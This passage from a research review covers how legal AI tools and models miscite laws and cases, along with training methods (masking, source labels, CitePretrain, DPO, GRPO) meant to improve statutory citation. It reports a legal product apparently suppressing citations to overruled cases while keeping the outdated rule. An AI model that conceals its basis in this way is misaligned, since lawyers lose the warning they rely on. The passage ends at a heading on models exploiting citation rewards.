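Westlaw generated an answer claiming that a paragraph in Bankruptcy Rule 4007 makes certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning they limit the court's power to hear the matter. The rule has no such paragraph. The claim seems to come from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search had retrieved. If so, the model attributed one court's view to the rules. A later Supreme Court decision had probably made that view obsolete.

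Lexis+ AI made another error when explaining the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets certain courts settle related legal issues together. It instead described the "clean hands" doctrine, which denies help to people who have acted in bad faith, and cited a case on clean hands. This error would be hard to catch by comparing the answer with its source, because the case could support everything in the description except the doctrine's name.

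In numerous responses, Westlaw relied on an overruled or reversed case without citing it. In one, an uncited exception matched the wording of a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw also added its citations after generating the text, and suppressed those to cases that its own database marked as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed the citation that would have alerted a lawyer but left the outdated rule in place.

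A second grader agreed with 85.4% of the final labels in a sample of 48 responses. Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions and don't present their rates as typical of everyday use. The products were changing during the study, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of errors to look for than of how often today's products make them.

### Errors in the reasoning of legal agents

An agent answers a question in several steps and can use tools, for example to search for statutes or fetch the text of an article. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent designs on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

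A language model searched the record of each run for 27 types of error. Nineteen of these concern the law, and the rest concern planning, memory and tool use. Four of the legal types involve choosing or citing a source.

| Type of error | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source fabrication | A law, case or document that doesn't exist | Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles |
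| Citation–content misapplication | A real source that doesn't apply or that the agent describes wrongly | Citing Article 1062 of the Civil Code for joint marital debts, when it governs joint marital property |
| Hierarchy error | Confusion about a source's rank, territory or issuing authority | Using a local regulation to override a higher-ranking statute |
| Granularity error | The wrong paragraph of the right article | Citing paragraph 2 of Article 142 instead of paragraph 1 |

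Source conflation can fall under misapplication or hierarchy errors, but neither category matches it exactly. Misapplication also includes simple misreadings and mix-ups between articles of the same law.

#### An upper limit for hierarchy errors

Zhou and colleagues report how often errors occurred in each broad group but not how often each of the four types occurred. One of their other results does set an upper limit for hierarchy errors. They measured how often pairs of errors appeared in the same run, using a ratio called lift:

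lift(s, t) = P(s and t) / (P(s) × P(t))

A lift of 1 means that errors s and t occur together as often as they would by chance. For hierarchy errors and confusion between competing legal theories, the lift was 7.07. Since P(s and t) can't exceed P(t), the lift can't exceed 1 / P(s). Hierarchy errors therefore occurred in at most about 14% of runs (1 / 7.07).

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the two errors have a common cause. That is possible, but a high lift between uncommon errors can come from a few runs. No similar calculation is possible for misapplication, the error type that probably contains most transferred rules.

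#### Why 89% is not a base rate

The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a design that alternates between reasoning and using tools, still made at least one error in 89.0% of runs. This doesn't mean a lawyer should expect errors in 89% of answers.

An agent's error rate on the benchmark's closed-ended questions is a poor estimate of its error rate on legal questions in general, mainly because of how the team selected them. Six models attempted each question four times, and the question entered the benchmark only if all 24 attempts failed. If this filter removed 950 of the 1,000 questions on an exam, an agent's error rate on the remaining 50 would be a very poor guide to its performance on the whole exam. Questions with wrong answer keys would also tend to pass the filter, although legal experts checked the keys to reduce this problem.

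The 1,872 closed-ended questions make up 55% of the benchmark. The open-ended ones didn't go through the same filter, but they often require long answers, which leave more room for error.

The measure is also strict, because one error anywhere is enough to flag a run. If the checking model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each check, a flawless run with 19 checks would have a 62% chance of being flagged at least once. In a validation test, the checking model agreed with human experts on 86.9% of decisions.

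#### Right answers with faulty reasoning

On the closed-ended questions, an average of 68% of the runs that reached the right answer contained at least one legal error in the agents' reasoning. The figure ranged from 61% to 78% across the combinations tested.

The choice of questions probably inflates this figure too. If six models have failed a question 24 times, an agent that gets it right is more likely than usual to have been lucky. Some of the errors also occurred in intermediate steps that a user might never see. Marking only the final choice would still miss these errors, as it would have with Bae's programs.

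Extra checking made little difference to the legal errors. The LawThinker agent design verifies the laws it has found in a separate stage. With it, GPT-5.4 made at least one legal error in 90.0% of runs, compared with 90.3% with the design that alternates between reasoning and tools. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 88.1% and 87.9%. The share of applicable legal error types found in each run was about two percentage points lower with LawThinker for these two models, but one or two points higher for the three Qwen models.

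An agent can retrieve the right text and still misuse it. Zhou and colleagues put this error in a separate category. In one of their examples, an agent retrieves five relevant statutes but reads only the first.

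## Training a model to remember which document a fact came from

A model can misuse the right texts even when it is given them. Another approach is to train the model to link each fact to a document and cite that document from memory. Few researchers have tried this. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counted 25 studies of attribution from a model's own memory, and 18 of them only tested existing models without changing their design or training data.

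### How pretraining packs documents together

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers usually split the text into sequences of a fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens. Few documents fit that length exactly, so in a step called packing, a program joins several documents into one sequence, puts a special token between them and cuts the last one short.

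Under standard causal masking, the model predicts each token from all the earlier tokens in the sequence, including those from other documents. If a sequence C contains the tokens x₁ to x_n, then

P(C) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

Suppose a training sequence contains the GDPR's article on data breaches, followed by the Saudi PDPL. While learning to predict the Saudi text, the model can attend to the GDPR's 72-hour deadline a few hundred tokens earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way to save computation, according to *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021).

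A document mask prevents this by changing the scores that determine how much one token attends to another. The mask in *Regret Pre-training* (2026) includes this rule for tokens i and j:

- If they belong to the same document, add 0 to the score.
- If they belong to different documents, add −∞, which reduces the attention between them to zero.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, compared a mask with three ways of packing documents without one. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. The table gives results for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

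| Training sequences | Perplexity | Questions answered correctly from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents, no mask | 9.07 | 8.0% |
| Documents from one source, no mask | 8.85 | 7.9% |
| Similar documents, no mask | 8.29 | 8.2% |
| Document mask | 8.08 | 11.0% |

The mask gave the best result on both measures and slowed training by only 4%. Its benefits were less consistent in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), where adding a mask to ordinary packing raised the reading comprehension score from 46.7% to 47.9% but slightly lowered the summarization score.

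Zhao and colleagues also joined two unrelated documents and measured the attention of models trained without a mask. At the 256th token of the second document, 45–52% of the attention went to the first document. The first document was also 256 tokens long, so even attention would have given 50%. The models apparently filtered out little of the unrelated text, though some of that attention may have gone to the first document's opening token, which often gets a large share whatever it is.

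These experiments measured general performance, not whether a model could name its source. The most direct evidence on attribution comes from *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that attention across documents "severely hurts attribution" because a document's identifier becomes linked to facts from its neighbours. This finding came from initial tests, for which the paper gives no figures, and all the main experiments used a mask to block this attention.

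Packing similar documents together could be particularly risky for law, because it would tend to put the GDPR next to laws with nearly the same wording. Without a mask between them, that may be the worst arrangement for teaching a model to tell these laws apart. However, *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on health records, cites earlier evidence that this kind of packing improves general performance.

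### Labels that name the source

Developers can also put a source label in front of each training document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled each web page with its domain name for the first 90% of training. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten general tests, the same as one trained on 240 billion tokens without labels.

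Random strings worked as well as the domain names, so the labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, and their meaning seems to matter little.

Labelling each training document with its domain name is unlikely to teach citation, because the model is trained to predict only the text that follows the label, not the label itself. Domain names are also too coarse to identify individual laws. The EU's official legal website hosts both the GDPR and the AI Act, so the two would get the same label.

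Other studies of labels have also focused on efficiency. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that labeling documents with their full web addresses sped up training, but labeling them by topic or quality did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also reported faster training when the model learned to predict labels placed after the text, which is closer to citing a source. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels on artificial grammars did worse when the prompt was too short to reveal what kind of text it came from. This could be a problem for legal questions, many of which are short.

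#### Choosing the answer for the right country

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran the closest test to choosing between two laws. They trained models on news articles, with or without labels for the web address, country and continent. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They paired each question with two countries and measured how often the model's preference shifted towards the right answer for both.

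| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Every model in the table was told the country in the prompt, so the difference comes from training. The difference is small, and a larger model helped far more than labels did. Each model had only one training run, so chance variation between runs could explain part of the difference.

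When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent's text out of the training data, the models predicted text from that continent less well, with or without labels. A label for Saudi law would presumably do little to help a model that had seen almost no Saudi law.

### Source-aware training

Khalifa and colleagues introduced a method that trains the model itself to produce a document's identifier. They created 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, such as where they studied or worked. Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

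The training had two stages:

1. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, continued its pretraining on all the documents, with their identifiers added.
2. It then practised answering questions and citing identifiers, using only half of the documents.

The test questions came from the other half, so the model had been trained on those documents and their identifiers but not on citing them. A program prevented the model from outputting identifiers that weren't in the training data.

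Placing the identifier once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model linked it to the document as a whole rather than to individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, it also gave the right identifier 47.3% of the time, compared with 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers.

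Repeating the document's identifier increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Another version added less text by putting the identifier only at the end, but the model had to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Reciting the document is practical when it is a few sentences about invented people, but not when it is a statute.

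The model also had to be trained on each document with its sentences in several different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Documents with more facts were harder to cite, which suggests that laws with hundreds of rules under one title may be hard to cite too.

The artificial data allowed a clean test of attribution, but it left out the main difficulty in law because each fact had a single source. Many data protection laws, for example, contain nearly the same rule.

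### CitePretrain

*CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real documents. The collection of about 392 million tokens included Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents that the models could not have seen. Each document's title served as its identifier. If two documents had the same title, a language model renamed one.

The method has five parts:

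1. **Adding titles.** A program adds the title to the end of each piece of a document. Huang and colleagues call this passive indexing.
2. **From source to fact.** A language model picks up to ten important names or concepts from each document. It then writes questions about them that mention the title, along with detailed answers.
3. **From fact to source.** A program finds related passages in two to four different documents. A language model writes a question that requires combining them, and an answer that gives a title for every claim.
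4. **Instruction tuning.** The model practises answering questions with citations.
5. **Restricted output.** When the model cites a source, it can choose only from the titles in the collection.

The second and third parts make up active indexing. They added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original text.

#### Results on four tasks

Two tasks require long answers, and an entailment model checks whether each cited document supports its claim. The other two require a single fact, and the citation must match the document the question came from. The table shows citation precision in percent. The first four columns of results are for Qwen-2.5-7B and the last two are for Qwen-2.5-3B.

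| Task and source | 7B, titles only | 7B, source to fact | 7B, fact to source | 7B, both directions | 3B, titles only | 3B, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA: long answers, Wikipedia | 24.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 30.9 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| ELI5: long answers, web pages | 8.9 | 18.6 | 28.0 | 29.3 | 7.1 | 19.7 |
| SciQAG: single facts, scientific papers | 2.4 | 23.6 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
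| RepliQA: single facts, fictional documents | 2.4 | 12.6 | 21.6 | 24.4 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

Both models improved most on the scientific papers, where the 7B model gained 30.2 points and the 3B model gained 18.9. Most of the improvement came from practice in going from facts to sources.

These are big gains from a very low starting point. On the scientific papers, about two thirds of the 7B model's citations still did not match the right paper. That figure slightly overstates the errors, because another document can also support an answer. In a check on RepliQA, this happened in 7% of examples.

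Repeating the document's title after every fact had worked for Khalifa and colleagues, but it gave only 2.5% on both single-fact tasks. Real documents express facts in too many ways for the model to rely on a fixed sentence.

GPT-4.1 scored 23.0% on the Wikipedia task and zero on web pages and scientific papers. This comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because its output was not limited to the known titles, and it had no way to learn the titles that a language model had written for some of the web pages.

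#### More data, or better data?

Active indexing used far more training text than passive indexing, which could explain the gains. Huang and colleagues tested this only on the fictional documents. More training passes over the same text and titles did not help, and adding paraphrases without practice in citing helped less than active indexing. With active indexing, precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the original amount.

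The team also asked the models to identify a document from different amounts of information. The table shows how often the right title came first.

| Training | From the full document | From part of the document | From the question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 27.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Titles only, more passes | 74.6% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 72.8% | 54.2% |

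Extra training passes taught the model to recognise whole documents but not to cite them for individual facts. A developer who tested only whether a model could name a law from its full text would therefore greatly overestimate how well the model could cite that law for individual facts.

Citation also improved with model size, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Results for models as large as today's best are unknown.

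#### Combining memory with search

A model that cites from memory doesn't have to read retrieved documents, which takes about 130 times as much input per question. Huang and colleagues also tested whether memory could make up for a poor search. They gave the model five retrieved documents and varied how many came from the better of two search methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the fictional documents.

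| Search | Memory only | Search only | Search first, memory if needed | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 31.9 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| Poor | 31.9 | 19.8 | 32.9 | 36.1 |

With a good search, memory added almost nothing. The model was right from memory but wrong with search on 8.3% of questions, and the system that used memory only when needed got 6% of these right. It rarely detected misleading search results.

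For a legal product with a well-maintained database, the benefit therefore looks small. The fallback could even do harm if the model fills a gap in the search results from memory and credits the rule to the wrong law.

### A constructed example with two statutes

Suppose a developer uses this method on the GDPR, which contains the 72-hour deadline, and the PDPL, which doesn't. The training examples might look like this, with titles in parentheses as citations:

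| Part of the method | Question or text | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Adding titles | The text of Article 20 of the PDPL | Saudi Personal Data Protection Law |
| From source to fact | How many hours does the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law allow for reporting a breach? | The law gives no number. It requires a report but leaves the details to regulations. |
| From fact to source | How do the EU and Saudi statutes set the deadline for reporting a breach? | The EU statute allows 72 hours where feasible (General Data Protection Regulation). The Saudi statute leaves the deadline to regulations (Saudi Personal Data Protection Law). |

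The last row is the most promising. The program searches for related passages in different documents, so it would often group similar laws, and the model would practise telling them apart.

The method could also reduce knowledge overshadowing, in which a model replaces a lesser-known law's rule with one from a better-known law. Questions are generated for each document regardless of how often it is mentioned on the web, so the model would get far more practice on the Saudi law, relative to the GDPR, than in ordinary pretraining.

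The training depends heavily on the accuracy of the model that writes the examples. One published example is about the film director Jack Arnold, who worked on the television series *Alias Smith and Jones*. The generated answer places the series in the 1950s, but it ran from 1971 to 1973. The filter checks titles and not claims, so if a similar mistake put "72 hours" next to the Saudi law's title, the filter would miss it and the training would teach the model a source conflation error.

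### Real titles can still be wrong

Limiting a model's citations to known titles prevents it from inventing sources, but it can still cite the GDPR when the answer comes from Saudi law. The Ontario tenancy experiment used a similar restriction for single provisions.

Restricting the model to a list of real laws may make some errors harder to find. A model that can't identify the source might otherwise invent a "Saudi Data Breach Act", which a check that the law exists would catch. If it has to choose from the list, a wrong answer would still be a real law and would pass that check. Letting the model answer that no listed source fits would reduce this risk, if it gives that answer when the source isn't on the list or it can't tell which one is right.

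Huang and colleagues found cases where the model cited the wrong document. In one, it correctly gave the date of the last game in Copenhagen's basketball season but cited the general Wikipedia article on Copenhagen. In another, it cited a document on smart-city technology for a claim about Boston's efforts to widen internet access, when the right source was a document on Boston's infrastructure. The wrong documents both had plausible titles. A model could easily make the same mistake with a general guide to data protection.

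### What the experiments leave untested

Huang and colleagues name law as a subject for future work. Three features of legislation could make the method less effective.

#### Nearly identical texts

Huang and colleagues checked whether their model was just guessing from titles. On the fictional documents, precision was 55.9% when the right title closely matched the question and answer, and still 40.0% when many other titles matched better. The model had therefore learned to do more than match titles. But the test compared only titles, and similar laws can resemble each other in both title and text.

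*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It trained models to output a tag for the dataset behind each answer, and the tags were right about 96% of the time. However, the five datasets were very different, with subjects such as medical advice and invented authors. A small separate classifier did slightly better, at about 98%, so most answers were easy to trace from their content or style.

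For answers that drew on two sources, Mo and colleagues counted the model as successful if both tags appeared somewhere in ten attempts. They did not penalize extra tags, so the test could miss source conflation errors.

*DataDignity* (2026) offers a better design. Its test for tracing answers to training documents includes "anti-documents", which cover the same topic as the right document but lack the fact that answers the question. Researchers could adapt this to law by training a model on pairs of invented statutes that differ only in country and deadline, then checking which one it cites.

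#### Amendments

When a legislature amends a law, a model that cites from memory needs more training. The old rule may remain linked to the law's title, and none of these experiments tested whether new training replaces that link. Putting a date in each title could help separate the versions. But CitePretrain merges near-duplicate documents before training, so a developer would have to change that step to keep two versions of one statute.

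Repeated training on only the fictional documents also lowered the model's accuracy on general trivia, from 56.0% to 50.5%. Accuracy fell almost as far when the text had no titles, so the main cause seems to be the narrow range of training material.

#### Citing the right article

A title identifies a law but not a provision. Treating every article as a separate document would fix this and might make citation easier, since Khalifa and colleagues found that documents with fewer facts were easier to cite. But the identifiers for articles of the same law would then differ only by number, as in "General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33" and "General Data Protection Regulation, Article 34".

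Models may struggle to link documents to numbers. In an early test by Huang and colleagues, a small model matched 53.3% of scientific papers to their titles but only 2.0% to numerical codes based on their subjects. Khalifa and colleagues got much better results with random numbers, so numerical identifiers can work. Adding each legal article's heading to its number would give the model more to learn from.

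*Internalizer* (2026), a method for turning documents into small additions to a model's weights, tags every chunk with its source document and its position in that document, because its developers expect the model to need this information to cite sources. For statutes, the position could be the article and paragraph number.

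## Fine-tuning a model to cite the right provision from retrieved law

Models that cite from memory often name the wrong document, even after training with a method such as CitePretrain. A developer can make the task easier by retrieving the likely provisions and training the model to pick the right one from them.

### Recalling a number and choosing a provision

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer continues training a finished model on examples of good answers. To teach citation, each example pairs a question with an answer that names the right provision. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises the loss

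L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. If the developer also puts retrieved provisions R in the input, each probability becomes P(y_t | x, R, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

Section numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't infer the number 33 from the content of a breach-notification rule. Without the retrieved law (R), it has to memorise a number for every rule. With R, it can copy the number printed beside the rule, though it still has to work out which rule answers the question.

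### The Ontario tenancy experiment

Asaria and colleagues compared these approaches on Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act and its main regulation, which together have 358 sections. They used a language model to generate 2,148 question-citation pairs from the legal text and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,473 of them. They then tested the approaches on 27 real questions from tenancy-law websites.

| Version | Sections retrieved | Questions with the right section retrieved | Citation score |
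|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | – | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned | None | – | 0.148 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 81.5% | 0.44 |
| Retrieval | 10 | 88.9% | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 5 | 81.5% | 0.333 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 10 | 88.9% | 0.481 |

Fine-tuning alone mostly taught the model what a citation looks like. The share of citations to non-existent provisions fell from 81% to about 15%, but the model still usually gave the wrong section.

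#### Retrieval and selection

A model that cites only retrieved sections can't cite one that the search missed. This gives an upper bound on its score:

citation score ≤ recall × P(correct selection | right section retrieved)

With ten retrieved sections, recall was 0.889, so even perfect selection would score only that much. The best version scored 0.481, which implies a selection rate of at least 0.481 / 0.889 = 0.54. This rate is an average credit rather than a strict probability, because the score gives half points for the right section with the wrong subsection. To reach the team's target of 0.70, the selection rate would have to rise to 0.79.

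Asaria and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps the model choose from a longer list, but the same calculation gives only mixed support. With ten sections, the implied selection rate was 0.54 with fine-tuning and 0.42 without it. With five sections, it was 0.41 with fine-tuning and 0.54 without it.

They also describe missed retrieval as the main source of error, but the scores suggest that selection was. The best version earned 13 of 27 possible points. It lost three points because the search missed the right section, and the other 11 because the model chose the wrong section, gave the wrong subsection, or left the subsection out.

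#### Why there were no fabricated citations

The model fabricated no citations in the main retrieval results, largely because it was prompted to cite only sections that the search returned. Prompting does not guarantee this, however, and the model fabricated 3.7% of its citations after it was retrained on a larger set of examples.

The remaining errors were therefore citations to real but wrong provisions. When the search missed the right section, the model typically cited another on a related topic. Some of these could be source conflation errors, such as citing the Act for a rule in the regulation, but the published results don't separate them from citations to the wrong section of the right instrument.

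#### What 27 questions can establish

Each question is worth 0.037, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.481 is about one question. The team also picked the ten-section setting after seeing its score on these same questions, which biases the comparison in its favour. It scored only 0.327 on 150 synthetic questions.

The versions with retrieval earned 9 to 13 points, while those without it earned at most 4. This gap is more informative than the order within each group, which could easily change with a different set of questions.

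### Small models and Bangladeshi law

In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether fine-tuning helps a model use the text it receives. They wrote 2,165 training examples in Bangla and English, covering six Bangladeshi acts and three schedules. Each prompt included the relevant law in the format later used for search results. In 712 examples, the model had to find the right section among four similar distractors.

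The team fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested them on 200 bar exam questions, in Bangla and in machine-translated English. Each model answered with no legal text, with five sections from a keyword search, and with five from an embedding search. A question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all three runs. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over both languages and both kinds of search.

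| Model size | Base, no law | Fine-tuned, no law | Base, retrieved law | Fine-tuned, retrieved law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 18.6 |
| 2 billion | 9.5 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | 22.5 | 18.0 | 29.1 | 28.3 |

Retrieved law hardly improved the two smaller models' scores before fine-tuning, but it raised them by about 8 points afterward. The base and fine-tuned versions of each model received the same sections, so better search can't explain the difference.

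Fine-tuning brought no overall benefit to the 4-billion-parameter model, which could already use retrieved law. The gain from retrieval rose from 6.6 to 10.2 points only because the fine-tuned model did worse when it was not given the law. Mahadi and colleagues suspect the cause was their training settings, which they had chosen for the smallest model.

Some of the improvement in the smaller models came from answers that were more consistent and easier for the scoring program to read. The smallest model gained 14.1 points under the three-run rule, but 7.3 when each answer was counted separately. The program couldn't read 26% of the 2-billion-parameter base model's answers to the Bangla questions, and fine-tuning reduced this to 0.2%.

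The exam tests whether the model picks the right option, not whether it cites the right law. In early trials without retrieval, however, the base models repeatedly cited India's 1973 Code of Criminal Procedure instead of Bangladesh's 1898 code. Mahadi and colleagues don't report how often this source conflation error occurred or whether fine-tuning stopped it. Their training material covers only Bangladeshi law, so the model gets no practice rejecting the Indian code when both codes appear in the search results.

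### LegalHalBench

In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models to cite Chinese law without retrieval. Their benchmark, LegalHalBench, has 1,988 questions on civil and criminal law. It distinguishes five kinds of error: a wrong law name, a wrong provision number, an invented provision, a real but irrelevant provision, and advice that contradicts the law.

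The benchmark has three measures. Statute relevance and the truthfulness of legal claims each get a score from 0 to 10. The third, the non-hallucinated statute rate (NHSR), is the share of cited statutes with the correct name, number and content:

NHSR = (1/N) Σ I(nameᵢ ∧ numberᵢ ∧ contentᵢ)

N is the number of statutes in the answer, and I is 1 if a citation's law name, article number and content are all correct and 0 otherwise. To check a citation, a program finds the real provision with the most similar text and compares it with the answer. If a model quotes the GDPR's 72-hour rule but calls it Article 33 of the Saudi law, the number and content match the GDPR but the name doesn't, so the citation scores 0.

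This procedure already includes the search of other laws needed to count source conflation errors. An evaluator would only have to list the citations that name one law but whose text matches another. Hu and colleagues report only the combined rate, which doesn't distinguish a wrong name from a wrong number or inaccurate wording.

#### Training with preferred and rejected answers

The team first fine-tuned two models on about 16,000 questions with answers that GPT-4-turbo had written with the help of real statutes. They then used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

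L = −log σ(β log [P(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [P(y_l | x) / P_ref(y_l | x)])

P_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, β controls how strongly the comparison counts, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Hu and colleagues' version, HIPO, repeats this process for three rounds:

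1. The model answers the training questions.
2. A program drops questions for which the model cited statutes accurately and gave an answer close to the reference.
3. For the remaining questions, the reference answer becomes the preferred one and the model's own answer the rejected one.
4. The model trains on these pairs, with an added term that rewards learning the reference answer itself.

| Model and training | NHSR | Relevance | Truthfulness |
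|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, base | 6.5% | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| GLM4-9B, fine-tuned | 26.9% | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| GLM4-9B, fine-tuned with HIPO | 38.4% | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 7.5% | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 24.2% | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned with HIPO | 27.4% | 5.9 | 9.2 |

The best model still made at least one error in 62% of the statutes it cited. The test requires accurate content as well as the right law, so the rate of citing the wrong law may be lower. GPT-4o scored 16.0% on the same measure, but its truthfulness score of 9.3 was higher than that of any trained model.

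After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2 cited more statutes accurately, but the statutes it cited were slightly less relevant. A model can therefore learn to recite provisions without learning which ones apply.

Hu and colleagues also tested retrieval, but they published only its effect on similarity to the reference answers. That comparison favours their fine-tuned models, which were trained on answers in a similar style. GPT-4-turbo wrote those training answers and may also have drafted the civil-law reference answers. The study doesn't establish whether fine-tuning or retrieval produces better citations, and it didn't test the two together.

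### Preference pairs with a wrong citation

Developers can create the rejected answers by inserting a specific error into a correct answer. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, using answers based on several regulatory documents at once. Each rejected answer changes one detail of the preferred answer, either a threshold, a unit, the scope, the strength of the obligation or a condition. For example, "70 MPa" might become "70 bar". Because only that detail changes, training concentrates on it. The method reduced detail errors by 42–61% compared with the baselines.

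None of the five categories covers a rule attributed to the wrong document, but the method would be easy to extend. To train the model to distinguish a law from its implementing regulation, the preferred answer could attribute Saudi Arabia's 72-hour deadline to Article 24 of the regulation, and the rejected answer could attribute it to Article 20 of the law.

*From Query to Counsel* (2026) comes closer to this with more than 43,000 Chinese legal consultations. A language model wrote the rejected answers, adding subtle flaws such as incorrect statutory references. It was told not to invent statutes, so many of the incorrect references probably point to real provisions, though the data doesn't distinguish citing the wrong law from citing the wrong article. The preferred answers are also about a third longer on average than the rejected ones (264 against 194), so a model could partly learn to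 favour longer answers.

Artificial errors can be too easy to detect. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, built pairs by corrupting verified citations to Ukrainian law, and a small trained model distinguished the good answers from the bad 99.7% of the time. Ovcharov warns that most of the corrupted citations can be detected from surface features. Swapping one law for another with similar wording would make a harder and more useful pair.

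*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses a different cause of conflation, in which the search returns only the wrong text. Its training set has 1,918 Australian legal questions, each given once with the correct passage and once with an incorrect one. When the passage is incorrect, the preferred response is that the context is insufficient and the rejected response is the true answer, so the model is penalised for answering from memory. How much this reduces source conflation would depend on how closely the incorrect passages resemble the correct ones.

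### Rewarding correct citations

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a prepared pair of answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question and a program gives each a reward r. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, used it to train models that receive about ten retrieved sections of Thai law. The citation reward has three parts:

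- **Format:** 1 point for an answer in the required structure.
- **Supplied sources:** 0.5 points if the answer cites only sections that were in the input.
- **Accuracy:** up to 1 point for the F1 score against the correct sections.

An answer must pass each check to earn points from the next. If two of the ten supplied sections are correct and the model cites one of them and one of the other eight, its F1 is 0.5 and it earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 of the 2.5 points. The score is the same whether the wrong section comes from the right act or another, so the reward penalises citing the wrong act, but no more than any other wrong citation from the input. If the model cites a section from outside the input, it earns only the format point.

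The table compares citation F1 for the base models, ordinary fine-tuning, and GRPO with an added reward for similarity to the reference answer. The models were trained on commercial law questions, so the tax rulings test whether citation skill transfers.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Commercial law: base | Fine-tuned | GRPO | Tax rulings: base | Fine-tuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
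| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Typhoon2 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

GRPO did better than ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison. On the tax rulings, ordinary fine-tuning made all three models worse, while GRPO improved only the two that had already received extra training on Thai text. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the search capped the score at 0.48 on tax rulings and 0.92 on commercial law. GPT-4o reached 0.44 on the tax rulings, so the search alone doesn't explain the small models' low scores.

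When training rewarded citations but not the answer itself, OpenThaiGPT's citation F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.67 on commercial law and below the base model's on tax rulings. Writing the right answer seems to help the model identify the sections that support it.

### How models exploit citation rewards

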